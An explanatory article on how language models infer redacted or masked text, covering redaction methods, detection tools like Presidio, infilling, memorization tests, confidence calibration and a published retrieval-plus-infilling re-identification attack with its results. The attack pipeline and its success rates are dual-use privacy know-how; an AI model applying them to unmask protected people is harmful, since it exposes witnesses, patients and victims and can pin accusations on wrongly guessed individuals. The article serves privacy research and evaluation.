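# How language models recover redacted, masked and substituted text

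## What redaction removes and what it leaves

Redaction means deleting or blacking out chosen words in a text before other people see it. Courts redact the names of witnesses and children in published rulings, governments redact files released under freedom-of-information laws, and hospitals redact patient notes before passing them to researchers. They remove only the sensitive parts so that the text stays useful, but a reader who knows enough about the world can often work out the missing words from the words around them. Until recently, this took a person with inside knowledge and time to spare. Now a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict words, can apply facts about many people, places and events to any document someone pastes into it.

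People use the word "redaction" for several different operations, and these leave different things behind. Take an invented sentence from an invented accident report:

> Joan Pettifer, 58, the only vet in Skelby, told the inquiry on 3 May that she had twice reported the leak at the Dunmore works.

Suppose an editor decides that the name, the age, the town, the date and the company must go.

| Treatment | Result |
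|---|---|
| Deletion | , the only vet in , told the inquiry on that she had twice reported the leak at the works. |
| Masking | ████ ████████, ██, the only vet in ██████, told the inquiry on █ ███ that she had twice reported the leak at the ███████ works. |
| Type label | [NAME], [AGE], the only vet in [TOWN], told the inquiry on [DATE] that she had twice reported the leak at the [COMPANY] works. |
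| Pseudonymization | Ruth Hobson, 61, the only vet in Arnby, told the inquiry on 19 June that she had twice reported the leak at the Fenwick works. |
| Full rewriting | A local professional told an inquiry about earlier warnings of a fault at an industrial site. |

Deletion leaves the least on the page, but a reader can find most of the gaps from the grammar. A place has to follow "the only vet in", and a day has to follow "on". Ochs and Habernal (2026) note in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* that deletion can break a sentence's syntax in this way. The company name is an exception, because "the leak at the works" is grammatical without it and a reader would not suspect that a word is missing.

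Masking puts a placeholder where the words stood, so a reader can see where text was removed. A fixed token such as [MASK] discloses only that position, and Ochs and Habernal write that this is true of placeholders in general. But the table uses one block for each letter, so a reader can rule out every town whose name does not have six letters. Ochs and Habernal's own illustration also reveals length, because it uses one asterisk for each character of the hidden name and phone number, and it leaves the last two letters of an email address visible. Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, avoid this in an example from a court case by using the same short row of asterisks for a five-letter city and the long name of a health authority.

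A type label is a mask that also shows what kind of thing was removed. It keeps the text readable but narrows the search for the original, because a reader who sees "[TOWN]" only has to consider towns.

Pseudonymization replaces real details with invented ones of the same kind, so the text stays grammatical and shows no gaps. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes decisions this way, with fictitious names for private individuals. European data-protection law uses the word more narrowly, for replacements that someone holding separate data can reverse. Any details the editor did not replace are still true. In the example, they describe a woman who is the only vet in her town and who warned twice about a leak.

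Full rewriting also changes words that nobody marked as sensitive. The other four treatments keep "she", "vet" and "twice", but full rewriting removes them, along with most of what an accident investigator would want to know.

### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or home address, points to one person by itself. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, town and occupation, each fit many people but in combination may fit only one. Pilán and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63 and 87 percent of the US population. The estimate is plausible because two sexes, 365 days and eighty years of births give about 58,000 combinations, far more than the number of residents in a typical US postal code, so most residents are the only person there with their combination.

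In running text, quasi-identifiers greatly outnumber direct identifiers. Pilán and colleagues had annotators decide which people, dates, places, organizations and numbers in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights had to be masked to protect a named individual. The annotators marked 4.4 percent of about 155,000 mentions as direct identifiers and 63 percent as quasi-identifiers that needed masking. Dates were the largest group, and the annotators masked about 90 percent of them. An editor who removes only names and reference numbers therefore leaves most of the identifying material in place.

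A longer list of things to remove can still miss details that identify someone. US health-privacy rules list 18 types of information to remove from medical records, but Pilán and colleagues object that these come nowhere near covering everything that can identify a patient. Ochs and Habernal call the list of identifying details "potentially unbounded". It might include a person's number of criminal convictions, the places they once visited or their physical appearance. Writing style can also identify an author, and it isn't contained in any particular word that an editor could black out. In the Skelby sentence, the most revealing words may be "the only vet in", which no ordinary list contains.

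Whether a detail identifies someone also depends on what outsiders can know. Under the annotators' instructions, third parties might well know the date of a hospital admission but would not know the exact time of a trip to the grocery store. Anything on the web counted as public knowledge, except that the annotators had to pretend the original judgment, which the court publishes, was unavailable. The exercise would otherwise have been pointless, because anyone could find the unmasked text by searching for a few surviving phrases.

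Fixed lists also remove too much. The annotators left about a third of the mentions in clear text, including many dates and organizations that a list-based tool would have deleted. When several annotators marked the same document, they agreed on the exact span and its identifier type only about two times in three. Some of this disagreement is error, but not all of it, since masking a person's town may protect them as well as masking their occupation.

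A text can also reveal private information about someone without identifying them. If every applicant of one nationality in a collection of rulings received the same verdict, then anyone who knows that a neighbour of that nationality is in the collection knows the neighbour's verdict, without finding the neighbour's ruling. Pilán and colleagues call this attribute disclosure, and masking names does not prevent it.

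### How software finds what to remove

Removal by hand is slow. Ochs and Habernal report that German courts still work this way and publish only 2 percent of their rulings as a result. Software has done this since at least 1996, when Latanya Sweeney's Scrub system used hand-written rules to find names, dates and phone numbers in hospital discharge summaries, then replaced them with values from a lookup table. It struggled with words whose meaning depended on context. Later systems added trained models, and Microsoft's Presidio, a popular open-source toolkit, combines rules with trained models.

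The first stage is detection. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of recognizers that run over the text, each looking for one or more types of information. Recognizers for information with a fixed form match a pattern, such as "nine digits". Patterns alone match too much. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists both US passport numbers and US Social Security numbers as having nine digits. The software therefore also looks for nearby words such as "passport". For payment cards, it also computes a checksum, which most random strings of digits fail because the last digit of a genuine card number is calculated from the others.

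Names have no fixed form, so Presidio uses a trained model to label words as people or places based on how they are used in the sentence. Each detection has a type, a start and end position, and a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score that counts. Raising the minimum reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Microsoft acknowledges that every detection method makes both kinds of error.

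Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* describes software that lets the user delete each detected item, mask it character by character, encrypt it or replace it with a realistic substitute. By default, the software replaces each item with a label for its type.

Such a tool would probably catch the name, the town and the date in the Skelby sentence. It is less likely to catch the company, because the standard list has no category for employers or occupations. Microsoft defines the target of detection as text that can "directly identify an individual". The list is somewhat wider, since it covers dates, places and nationalities, but the software does not check whether several harmless details together identify one person. Users can add their own terms, but they have to think of them beforehand.

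One unmasked mention reveals a name even if the software masks all the others, so the percentage of mentions masked overstates how well a tool protects names. Pilán and colleagues therefore count a name as protected only when the tool has masked every mention of it. If a tool caught 95 percent of mentions and its errors were independent, it would fully hide a name with four mentions about 81 percent of the time, and a name with twenty mentions about 36 percent of the time. These figures are only rough because real errors cluster. A tool may catch "John Smith" on every page but miss "Smith" alone, and Ochs and Habernal point out that Presidio does not link different mentions of the same person.

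Something similar happened when the US Justice Department released its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in January 2026. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes a transcript of a survivor's testimony in which the department had redacted her name everywhere except the last page, where a lawyer thanked her by name. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) reports that Associated Press reporters found names that the department had blacked out in one copy of a document but left exposed in another. The deputy attorney general put the errors at 0.001 percent of the material, while lawyers told the court that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. Both statements could be true, because the share of pages with an error is a poor measure of how many people remain hidden.

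### What removal is for

Most redaction hides a fact from human readers. A court wants the public to follow its reasoning without learning who the child was.

A newer practice hides facts from a language model. A company may want a model's help with a customer's letter without revealing the customer's name to the firm that runs the model. LiteLLM is a program that relays requests to models, and its documentation page *PII, PHI Masking* shows Presidio masking personal details in requests before they reach the model. Developers also remove phone numbers and internet addresses from the text they use to train models.

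A keyword filter blocks a request that contains a listed word, or removes the word from the request. The operator uses the filter to stop the model from acting on the request, not to keep the word secret, since the word already appears many times in the model's training data.

All of these uses assume that the reader cannot supply the missing part. The court assumes that the public cannot restore the name, and the company assumes that the model cannot tell whose letter it is processing. The filter's operator assumes that a request without the forbidden word no longer conveys the forbidden request. An example of partial detection in Microsoft's documentation for Presidio shows how easily the assumption fails. The example uses the line "My name is Inigo Montoya. You Killed my Father. Prepare to die." If the software catches only the first name, "Montoya" stays in the text. Even if it removes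 both names, anyone who has seen *The Princess Bride* can fill the gap at once.

Removed details are harder to recover when the text is about obscure people. Ochs and Habernal acknowledge that humans have partly reconstructed such details, but with significant effort and background knowledge. How much language models reduce that effort is disputed, and Ochs and Habernal suspect that published attacks largely overstate the reduction.

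### Exposed text and inferred text

In many well-known redaction failures, readers can recover the hidden text without guessing. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Best Practices Redaction of Information* warns lawyers not to hide words by turning the font white or placing black boxes over them in a word processor, because the words may stay in the file. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 readers recovered blacked-out passages from an earlier batch of Epstein files by copying and pasting them. The Justice Department replied that the redactions dated from the original court filings and that it had reproduced the documents as it held them. In the January release, Sisak and colleagues found redactions that readers could remove by double-clicking.

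Some PDF files still leak information about redacted text after the software has deleted the letters under the box. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) showed that PDFs can preserve tiny horizontal shifts in the positions of characters, which carry information about the deleted text. They used these shifts to recover first and last names, and found that 11 popular redaction tools, including Adobe Acrobat, leaked information about the text they had removed.

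In these cases the file still contains the answer or a measurable trace of it, which better software can remove. A sound redaction leaves only the surrounding words. A reader may still be able to infer a missing name from those words and outside knowledge, and software cannot prevent this because the clues are in text the publisher meant to release. Language models matter mainly for this kind of inference, since copying exposed text does not require one. Inferred answers need more checking than text copied from under a black box, which is the original wording. An inferred name may be wrong and may attach an accusation to someone who had nothing to do with the case.

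## How a language model fills a gap

In infilling, a model predicts the missing words in a gap from the text on both sides. The model works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most probable tokens are its best guesses. In "The capital of France is [MASK]", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris". In "She bought a [MASK]", it is spread over thousands of nouns. If the missing text is longer than one token, the model predicts one token at a time, computing each token's probability with the earlier ones already in place. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities.

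Some models learn this task directly. *BERT* (2018) describes a model trained on books and Wikipedia articles to predict randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the share of hidden tokens as 15 percent. After each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, which is larger when the model gave the right token a lower probability. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty.

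Most chat models instead learn to predict the next token from the tokens before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a special case of the same exercise, in which the mask also covers everything to the right of the gap. The difference matters for redaction because the best clues often come after the gap. In the Skelby sentence, the name comes first and "the only vet in Skelby" follows it, so a model that could use only the words on the left would have no clues to the name.

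Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, trained left-to-right models to fill gaps by moving a span from the middle of a training document to the end. The model receives the text on both sides of the gap before the missing span, so it can fill the gap by next-token prediction. Training on a large share of documents rearranged this way did not harm the model's ordinary left-to-right writing.

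An attacker using a chat model doesn't need any special training. The attacker pastes in the whole document, placeholders included, and asks what belongs in them, so the model has the text on both sides of each gap before it answers. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt of this kind on passages from novels. The prompt asked for a single proper name and required a guess even if the model was uncertain. The companies that run chat models do not always disclose the probabilities behind an answer. Without them, an attacker who wants more than one candidate can ask for a ranked list, or ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears.

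### How much a gap hides

Surprisal measures how unexpected the removed text is, given the text that remains:

surprisal = −log₂ P(removed text | surrounding text)

Bits measure how much information a gap hides. Suppose a gap holds one of 1,024 equally likely names. Each name has a probability of 1/1,024, and narrowing the list to one name takes ten halvings, so the gap hides 10 bits. If half the names belong to women and the next sentence refers to the person as "she", 512 candidates remain and the gap hides 9 bits. If the rest of the document raises the right name's probability to one half, the gap hides only 1 bit.

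Context can also point towards the wrong person. If it lowers the probability of the right name to 1 in 4,096, the gap hides 12 bits, more than it would with no context.

An attacker who can try several answers also cares about rank, meaning how many candidates the model puts ahead of the right one. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) point out that rank and surprisal can give different results. If one wrong word gets nearly all the probability, the right word has a high surprisal but may still be second on the list.

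Experiments on guessing missing text are much older than language models. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and gave them the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Most of the misses came at the start of a word or syllable, where many continuations were still possible. In another passage, the person kept guessing each character until they got it right, and needed only one guess for 79 of 102.

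Shannon estimated from counts like these that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who has seen the hundred letters before it. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the figure would be 4.7 bits. The estimate is fragile because, as Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii note in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, it came from a single subject. They repeated the experiment with a crowd of online workers.

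These averages are a poor guide to redaction, because the words editors remove are not average. Shannon put the probability of "the" at 0.071, which gives it a surprisal of 3.8 bits without context. On the same frequency curve, the 8,727th most common word has a surprisal of about 16 bits. Most names are rare, and whether context lowers a name's surprisal depends largely on whose name it is.

### Famous names and private names

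A language model can very likely recover the name missing from the sentence "On 20 July 1969, [NAME] became the first person to walk on the Moon" because the fact appears in so many of its training documents.

The Skelby sentence with type labels reads "[NAME], [AGE], the only vet in [TOWN]". The context narrows the missing words to a woman's name, the age of a working adult and a place small enough to have one vet. It doesn't make "Joan Pettifer" more likely than thousands of other names. The phrase "the only vet in" identifies Pettifer to a neighbour and might help someone who can search a register of vets, but it doesn't help a model whose training data didn't include her.

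In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why a better model does not solve this problem. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples and apply to new words. A birthday follows no pattern, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person. Most people's names follow no pattern either. Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, adds that models often lump together people who rarely appear in the data, which limits how well the models can reconstruct what is unique to each person.

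### Where a right guess comes from

A model can arrive at a right answer in several ways, as these gaps illustrate:

| Source of the guess | Gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | She has worked there [MASK] 2009. | since |
| Common frequency | The witness gave his name as John [SURNAME]. | Smith |
| General fact | The armistice took effect on 11 November [YEAR]. | 1918 |
| Cultural reference | Superstitious actors say "the Scottish play" instead of [TITLE]. | Macbeth |
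| Chain of facts | He grew up in Mozart's birthplace, in what is now [COUNTRY]. | Austria |
| Memorized text | Stay gold, [NAME], stay gold. | Ponyboy |

Shannon attributed people's skill at completing phrases to their familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar. This knowledge helps a lot with ordinary words but hardly at all with names. Chang and colleagues removed names from novels and found that always guessing "Mary", the most frequent name in the set, was right 0.6 percent of the time. Guessing the most frequent value should work better when there are only a few possible values, such as the month of a hearing.

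### General facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, chosen to be hard to guess. In one test, the model continued an article from just before the missing detail, much as it would continue a redacted document that stops at the gap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95 to 98 percent of the facts this way. When asked about the same facts in stand-alone questions, they failed on 26 to 34 percent without writing out any reasoning first, and on 11 to 12 percent with reasoning.

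These results suggest that a redacted document can be a better prompt than a direct question. Redaction leaves most of the original wording in place, and models recall a fact best when the prompt's wording is close to that of their training data. The advantage exists only if the training data included similar text.

Obscurity makes recall harder even when the model has stored the fact. Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 85 percent of the stored facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 63 percent of those from the least visited fifth. A witness in a local inquiry is far more obscure than anyone in this test, since even the least visited pages are in Wikipedia. Popularity also does not help every model in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared entities at three levels of popularity. GPT-5.4 produced more of the true facts about the most popular entities than about the least popular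 (recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47), but a larger share of what it produced was wrong (precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62).

Recall also depends on whether the question follows the order of the original text. Calderon and colleagues use the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can name the club when given the band may fail to name the band when given the club. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74 percent when the question reversed it. The difference disappeared in multiple-choice versions, where the models only had to recognize the right answer. An attacker with a shortlist of suspects therefore has an easier task than one without a shortlist.

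### Cultural references and memorized text

Many expressions stand in for a name or a word that the writer leaves out. "The Iron Lady" means Margaret Thatcher, and "passed away" means died. A prince who suspects his uncle of murdering his father is Hamlet, even if an editor has removed or changed his name. Song lyrics and well-known quotations, like the line from *The Princess Bride*, work the same way. If an editor blacks out a name but leaves the nickname or the plot, anyone who shares the culture can still work out the name.

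The best evidence on how far models fill gaps from memory comes from novels. Chang and colleagues took passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained only one name, a character's, which they replaced with a mask. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and scored 0 percent. The passages alone give so little information about the name that a right answer means the model knew the book. GPT-4 scored 98 percent on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent on the first *Harry Potter* book.

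Scores rose with the number of copies of a book's text on the web. GPT-4 averaged 24 percent on novels published before 1923, which are free to copy, but only 2 percent on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain, and slightly under 2 percent on novels by Black authors. A cultural clue such as a nickname therefore helps a model much more if it comes from a best-seller than if it comes from a local radio serial.

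The 98 percent for *Alice* probably overstates GPT-4's memory of individual passages. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) argue in *OWL* that the earlier test overused common names such as "Alice", so a model that recognized the book could usually be right by giving the heroine's name each time. They balanced the names across passages from 20 popular novels. GPT-4o, a later model, correctly filled in 39 percent of the masked names in English. When it could see the name, it identified the book and author for 92 percent of the same passages. Scores were close to zero on books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen in training.

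Recognizing a book narrows the answer to its characters, but the model still has to work out which one is in the scene. The mistakes in the name test fit this explanation, since 93 percent were other characters' names, some from the same book.

A model can sometimes recognize a passage even after its wording has changed. Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Sesotho and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of the books. GPT-4o still identified 69 percent of the passages but restored only 6 percent of the masked names. Shuffling the words of an English passage lowered scores on the name test by about 12 percentage points. So paraphrasing may keep a model from restoring a name even when the model can still tell which story the passage comes from.

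It is hard to tell whether a language model has memorized a text's exact words or only knows the story. Ravichander and colleagues used a small model to find the words in a passage with high surprisal, meaning those that are hard to predict from context. They then masked these words one at a time and asked a larger model to restore them. If the larger model succeeded, it probably remembered the text, since the context alone was not enough. They counted a passage as memorized if the model restored at least two such words. When the masked words were character names, 82 percent of the passages they flagged for GPT-4 came from well-known books rather than from books too recent to be in its training data. With the usual method, which asks the model to continue a passage from its opening words, the figure was 57 percent.

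The test did less well on newspapers. Its most precise version on GPT-4 was right about 70 percent of the articles it flagged, but it flagged only 14 percent of those that the *New York Times* accuses OpenAI of using. Studies of privacy attacks also have to separate memory from inference, often in text that is closer to news than to famous fiction.

### Chains of facts

Some gaps need two or more facts in sequence, as when a report mentions "the minister's home state" and masks the state's capital. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on a test in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found internal activity that represented Dallas being in Texas, and separate activity that connected Texas with Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento",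 so it was using the middle step and not just a stored link between Dallas and Austin. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from Gemma 2 27B. The prompts listed pairs of items without naming what linked them. The model first formed a representation of the missing link and then found the answer.

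A model can answer such a question correctly without following the chain. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it often appears near Johansson's name or is a common answer to questions about countries. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

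Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), wrote questions designed to make such shortcuts difficult. In one, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 percent for the much older GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini had no official way to switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt allows a small chance that its scores are much too high.

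Models can also combine newly learned facts with facts they already knew. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed to connect two invented facts taught through extra training, but could connect an invented fact with a real one. An attacker can usually avoid these limits by letting the model write out its reasoning, which turns each step into a simple question. The model still needs to know every fact in the chain, but any gap it has already filled correctly can provide one of them.

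### Why a fluent guess can be wrong

A model can learn what a birthday or a surname looks like without learning whose it is. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and all in the requested format. Disagreement between attempts suggests that a model is guessing, and an attacker can check for it by asking again.

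Kalai and colleagues argue that this habit persists because of how models are tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that declines to answer when uncertain. Tests of infilling that count only exact matches have the same flaw, and a prompt that requires a guess makes the problem worse. In Srivastava and colleagues' name test, the model declined to answer in only 0.1 percent of the failures.

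Chang and colleagues found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 got a name wrong, the name they gave was more likely to come from a book they had memorized than from one they had not. A model filling a gap in an obscure document may similarly guess a prominent person who fits the description.

Models can sometimes decline to answer instead of guessing. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines factual questions by default, and that a signal for familiar names turns this refusal off. The signal can misfire when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, and the model then invents an answer. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models invent more about concepts that appear less often in their training data, and they treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

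### How far to trust a model's confidence

An attacker could keep only the guesses the model gives with high confidence. That works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. Still, answers given with higher confidence were right more often.

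The models were most overconfident on the hardest questions. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. For the narrowest range, they estimated a 34 percent chance, but only about 10 percent of the guesses were that close. On easy questions, they were often too cautious. Guessing a private person's name is very hard, so a model's confidence in such a guess deserves particular suspicion, although none of these tests used redacted documents.

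Newer models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence and was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on straightforward questions and slightly overconfident when the test buried the relevant evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models had better confidence scores than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

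Models also tend to be overconfident about local knowledge. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of facts about Korean culture, found that models often stated nearly 100 percent confidence in wrong answers. Some smaller models built for Korean had lower calibration errors than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can read its token probabilities instead of asking how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

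Even perfect calibration does not show which answers are wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can get a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if it always answers, even when its confidence is low. A perfectly calibrated model that names 1,000 people with 60 percent confidence in each name will get about 400 of them wrong.

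## Restoring masked passages with background documents

A model that never learned who Joan Pettifer is can still restore her name if an attacker finds a newspaper article that names the only vet in Skelby and pastes it in beside the redacted report. The model then only has to copy the name. Texts that an attacker can search and give to the model are called background documents. Charpentier and Lison (2025) automated this attack in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* and measured how many masked passages it restored as the collection of background documents grew.

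### How the attack works

The attack starts with a keyword search. A program compares the redacted document with everything in the attacker's collection and keeps the 100 documents that resemble it most.

A second search then deals with one gap at a time. The program cuts the 100 documents into overlapping passages of about 600 characters and uses the text around the gap to rank them by how likely they are to contain the missing words. Charpentier and Lison trained this search on Wikipedia biographies, using passages that did and did not contain the removed text. If a sentence says an applicant was born in "the German city of [MASK]" and the missing word is Aachen, a passage that describes Aachen as Germany's westernmost city is a good result.

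A language model receives the best passages and the text around the gap, then guesses what is missing. Charpentier and Lison tried two models. They trained GLM, a gap-filling model with 335 million parameters, further on about 160,000 examples from Wikipedia and usually gave it only the top passage. Mistral-Nemo, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, received the top ten passages and no extra training.

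The program writes the guess into the document, picks another gap at random and repeats until no gaps are left. Each guess, right or wrong, therefore becomes a clue to the remaining gaps.

### Three collections of documents

The first test used 298 Wikipedia biographies in which software had masked every name, place, date and number it detected. Biographies are convenient because anyone can check the answers, but Pilán and colleagues warn that they represent ordinary private documents poorly. Details about people notable enough for Wikipedia are much easier to find, and other websites copy Wikipedia's text so often that rare facts look common.

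The second collection was the 127 test cases of the Text Anonymization Benchmark, which Pilán and colleagues built from European Court of Human Rights judgments, partly to avoid these problems. The judgments describe real people, not only public figures, and contain a wider range of personal details than most medical records. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo spent about 800 hours marking them, or 22 minutes per case. The students worked on cases against countries whose language they knew, and for each case they received the name of one person to protect. They marked only the introduction and the statement of facts, which hold most of the identifying details. Software suggested what to mark, and the students corrected or added about 24 percent of the mentions. Because the original judgments are public, researchers can check every guess, but the models may also have seen the judgments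 in training.

The third collection was 298 clinical notes on 85 invented patients. A simulator generated the patients' records, and a tool based on GPT-4 turned the records into notes.

### Four levels of background knowledge

At the lowest level, the attacker has no background documents, and the model must rely on the redacted text and its own memory.

The next level adds general documents. For the biographies, these were the 4.7 million Wikipedia articles that are not biographies. For the clinical notes, they were 1,146 structured patient records, including those of the 85 patients. For the court cases, they were 28,569 legal summaries, reports and notices of pending cases. Charpentier and Lison also had Mistral write a news article, a blog post and a court report about each test case from the court's ruling, and they added all three to the collection. For the court cases, then, even the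 general documents give an attacker detailed coverage of the case.

The third level adds the unredacted versions of all the documents except the one under attack. The highest level adds that one too.

The table gives the exact-match rate at each level, meaning the percentage of gaps for which the model wrote precisely the removed text.

| Background documents | Biographies, GLM | Court cases, GLM | Court cases, Mistral | Clinical notes, GLM | Clinical notes, Mistral |
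|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18.3 | 4.8 |
| General documents | 7.6 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| Plus other originals | 9.6 | 14.3 | 11.0 | 42.3 | 19.9 |
| Plus the original itself | 80.1 | 66.0 | 37.3 | 90.9 | 30.2 |

### What the 80 percent figure means

The paper's abstract gives the main result as the recovery of "as many as 80%" of masked passages. This figure comes only from the biography test in which the attacker's collection included the unredacted biography, so the attacker could read the original instead of guessing. The test is still useful as a worst case, for example when an organization redacts a document that has already leaked, but it mainly measures whether the program can find a known text and copy from it. Without the original, the same model restored less than 10% of the passages.

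The search results explain most of the jump. When the original biography was in the collection, 98 percent of the missing passages appeared somewhere in the 100 documents, and for 88 percent of those, the top-ranked passage contained the answer. Together, these figures mean the top-ranked passage contained the answer for about 86 percent of gaps. GLM restored 80 percent, so it was good at copying an answer when the search found one. Without the original, the top-ranked passage contained the answer for only about 8 percent of gaps.

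On the court cases, when the search used general documents, the top passage contained the missing words for roughly 24 percent of gaps, but GLM restored only 11 percent. A passage can contain the right words by coincidence. Charpentier and Lison give the example of a passage about "four objects", which doesn't help show that someone won four gold medals.

For the clinical notes, the general documents hardly changed the results, even though they included the patients' own records. Charpentier and Lison suggest that the model could not extract facts from the records' computer-readable format. GLM's rate more than doubled when the collection included the other original notes, probably because many patients had several notes that repeated the same details.

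### Names and numbers are the hardest to restore

Gaps with few plausible answers were the easiest to fill. In the biographies, with no background documents, GLM restored 51 percent of ordinals such as "first" and 28 percent of plain numbers, but only 0.8 percent of people's names. The figure for names rose to 2.5 percent with everyone else's biography added, and to 74 percent with the person's own.

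The court cases show the same divide between quasi-identifiers and direct identifiers:

| Background documents (court cases, GLM) | Direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| General documents | 0.8 | 12.1 |
| Plus other originals | 0.8 | 15.4 |
| Plus the original itself | 28.6 | 68.9 |

Mistral was a partial exception, restoring 5.7 percent of direct identifiers with general documents. It did better on reference numbers than on people's names, of which it restored about 1 percent. Its rate for direct identifiers fell back to 0.9 percent when the collection also included the other rulings.

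Charpentier and Lison conclude that an attacker with even modest background knowledge can correctly restore most quasi-identifiers. Their exact-match results don't support this, since neither model restored more than about 15 percent without the original. Their more lenient measure gives credit for each piece of a guess that also appears in the removed text, and Mistral's score of 49 percent on quasi-identifiers comes closer to supporting the claim. But this measure overstates accuracy on dates and numbers. With no background documents, Mistral scored 43 percent on reference numbers and identification codes without getting any right, presumably because its guesses shared some digits with the answers.

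Exact match can be too strict. Charpentier and Lison show the opening of a judgment against Poland with five gaps: the application's number and date, the applicant's name, the name of the government's lawyer, and the date the court notified the government. With no background documents, GLM gave the applicant and the lawyer the same name. Given the other rulings, it named the lawyer correctly, probably because he also appears in other Polish cases. Mistral also gave the right name but left out "Mr", so exact match counted the answer as wrong.

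Even with the original judgment in the collection, GLM filled only two of the five gaps correctly. It got the applicant's name, the application number and the application date wrong. Mistral gave the same wrong name and date, so both models probably copied them from another Polish case. The search can easily pick the wrong judgment because the court's judgments open with nearly identical sentences.

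### From filled gaps to a name

Restoring dates and places matters most if it helps an attacker work out who the document is about. Charpentier and Lison tested whether it does by training another model to read a filled-in document and rank a list of candidates. For the court cases, the list had 127 names, one for each case, so a random guess would be right 0.8 percent of the time.

The ranking model put the right person first in seven of the 127 cases (5.5 percent) when every gap was still masked. It did so in nine cases after GLM filled the gaps using general documents, and in six when GLM could also use the other rulings. These differences are too small to show that filling the gaps helped. When the collection included the original ruling, the model put the right person first in 47 cases (37 percent) and in the top ten in 61 percent of cases.

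The ranking model did much better on the clinical notes. It ranked the right patient first for 46 percent of the fully masked notes, and for 83 percent after GLM had filled the gaps with access to the original. There were only 85 candidates, and Charpentier and Lison suspect that the artificial notes contain clues that real ones would not.

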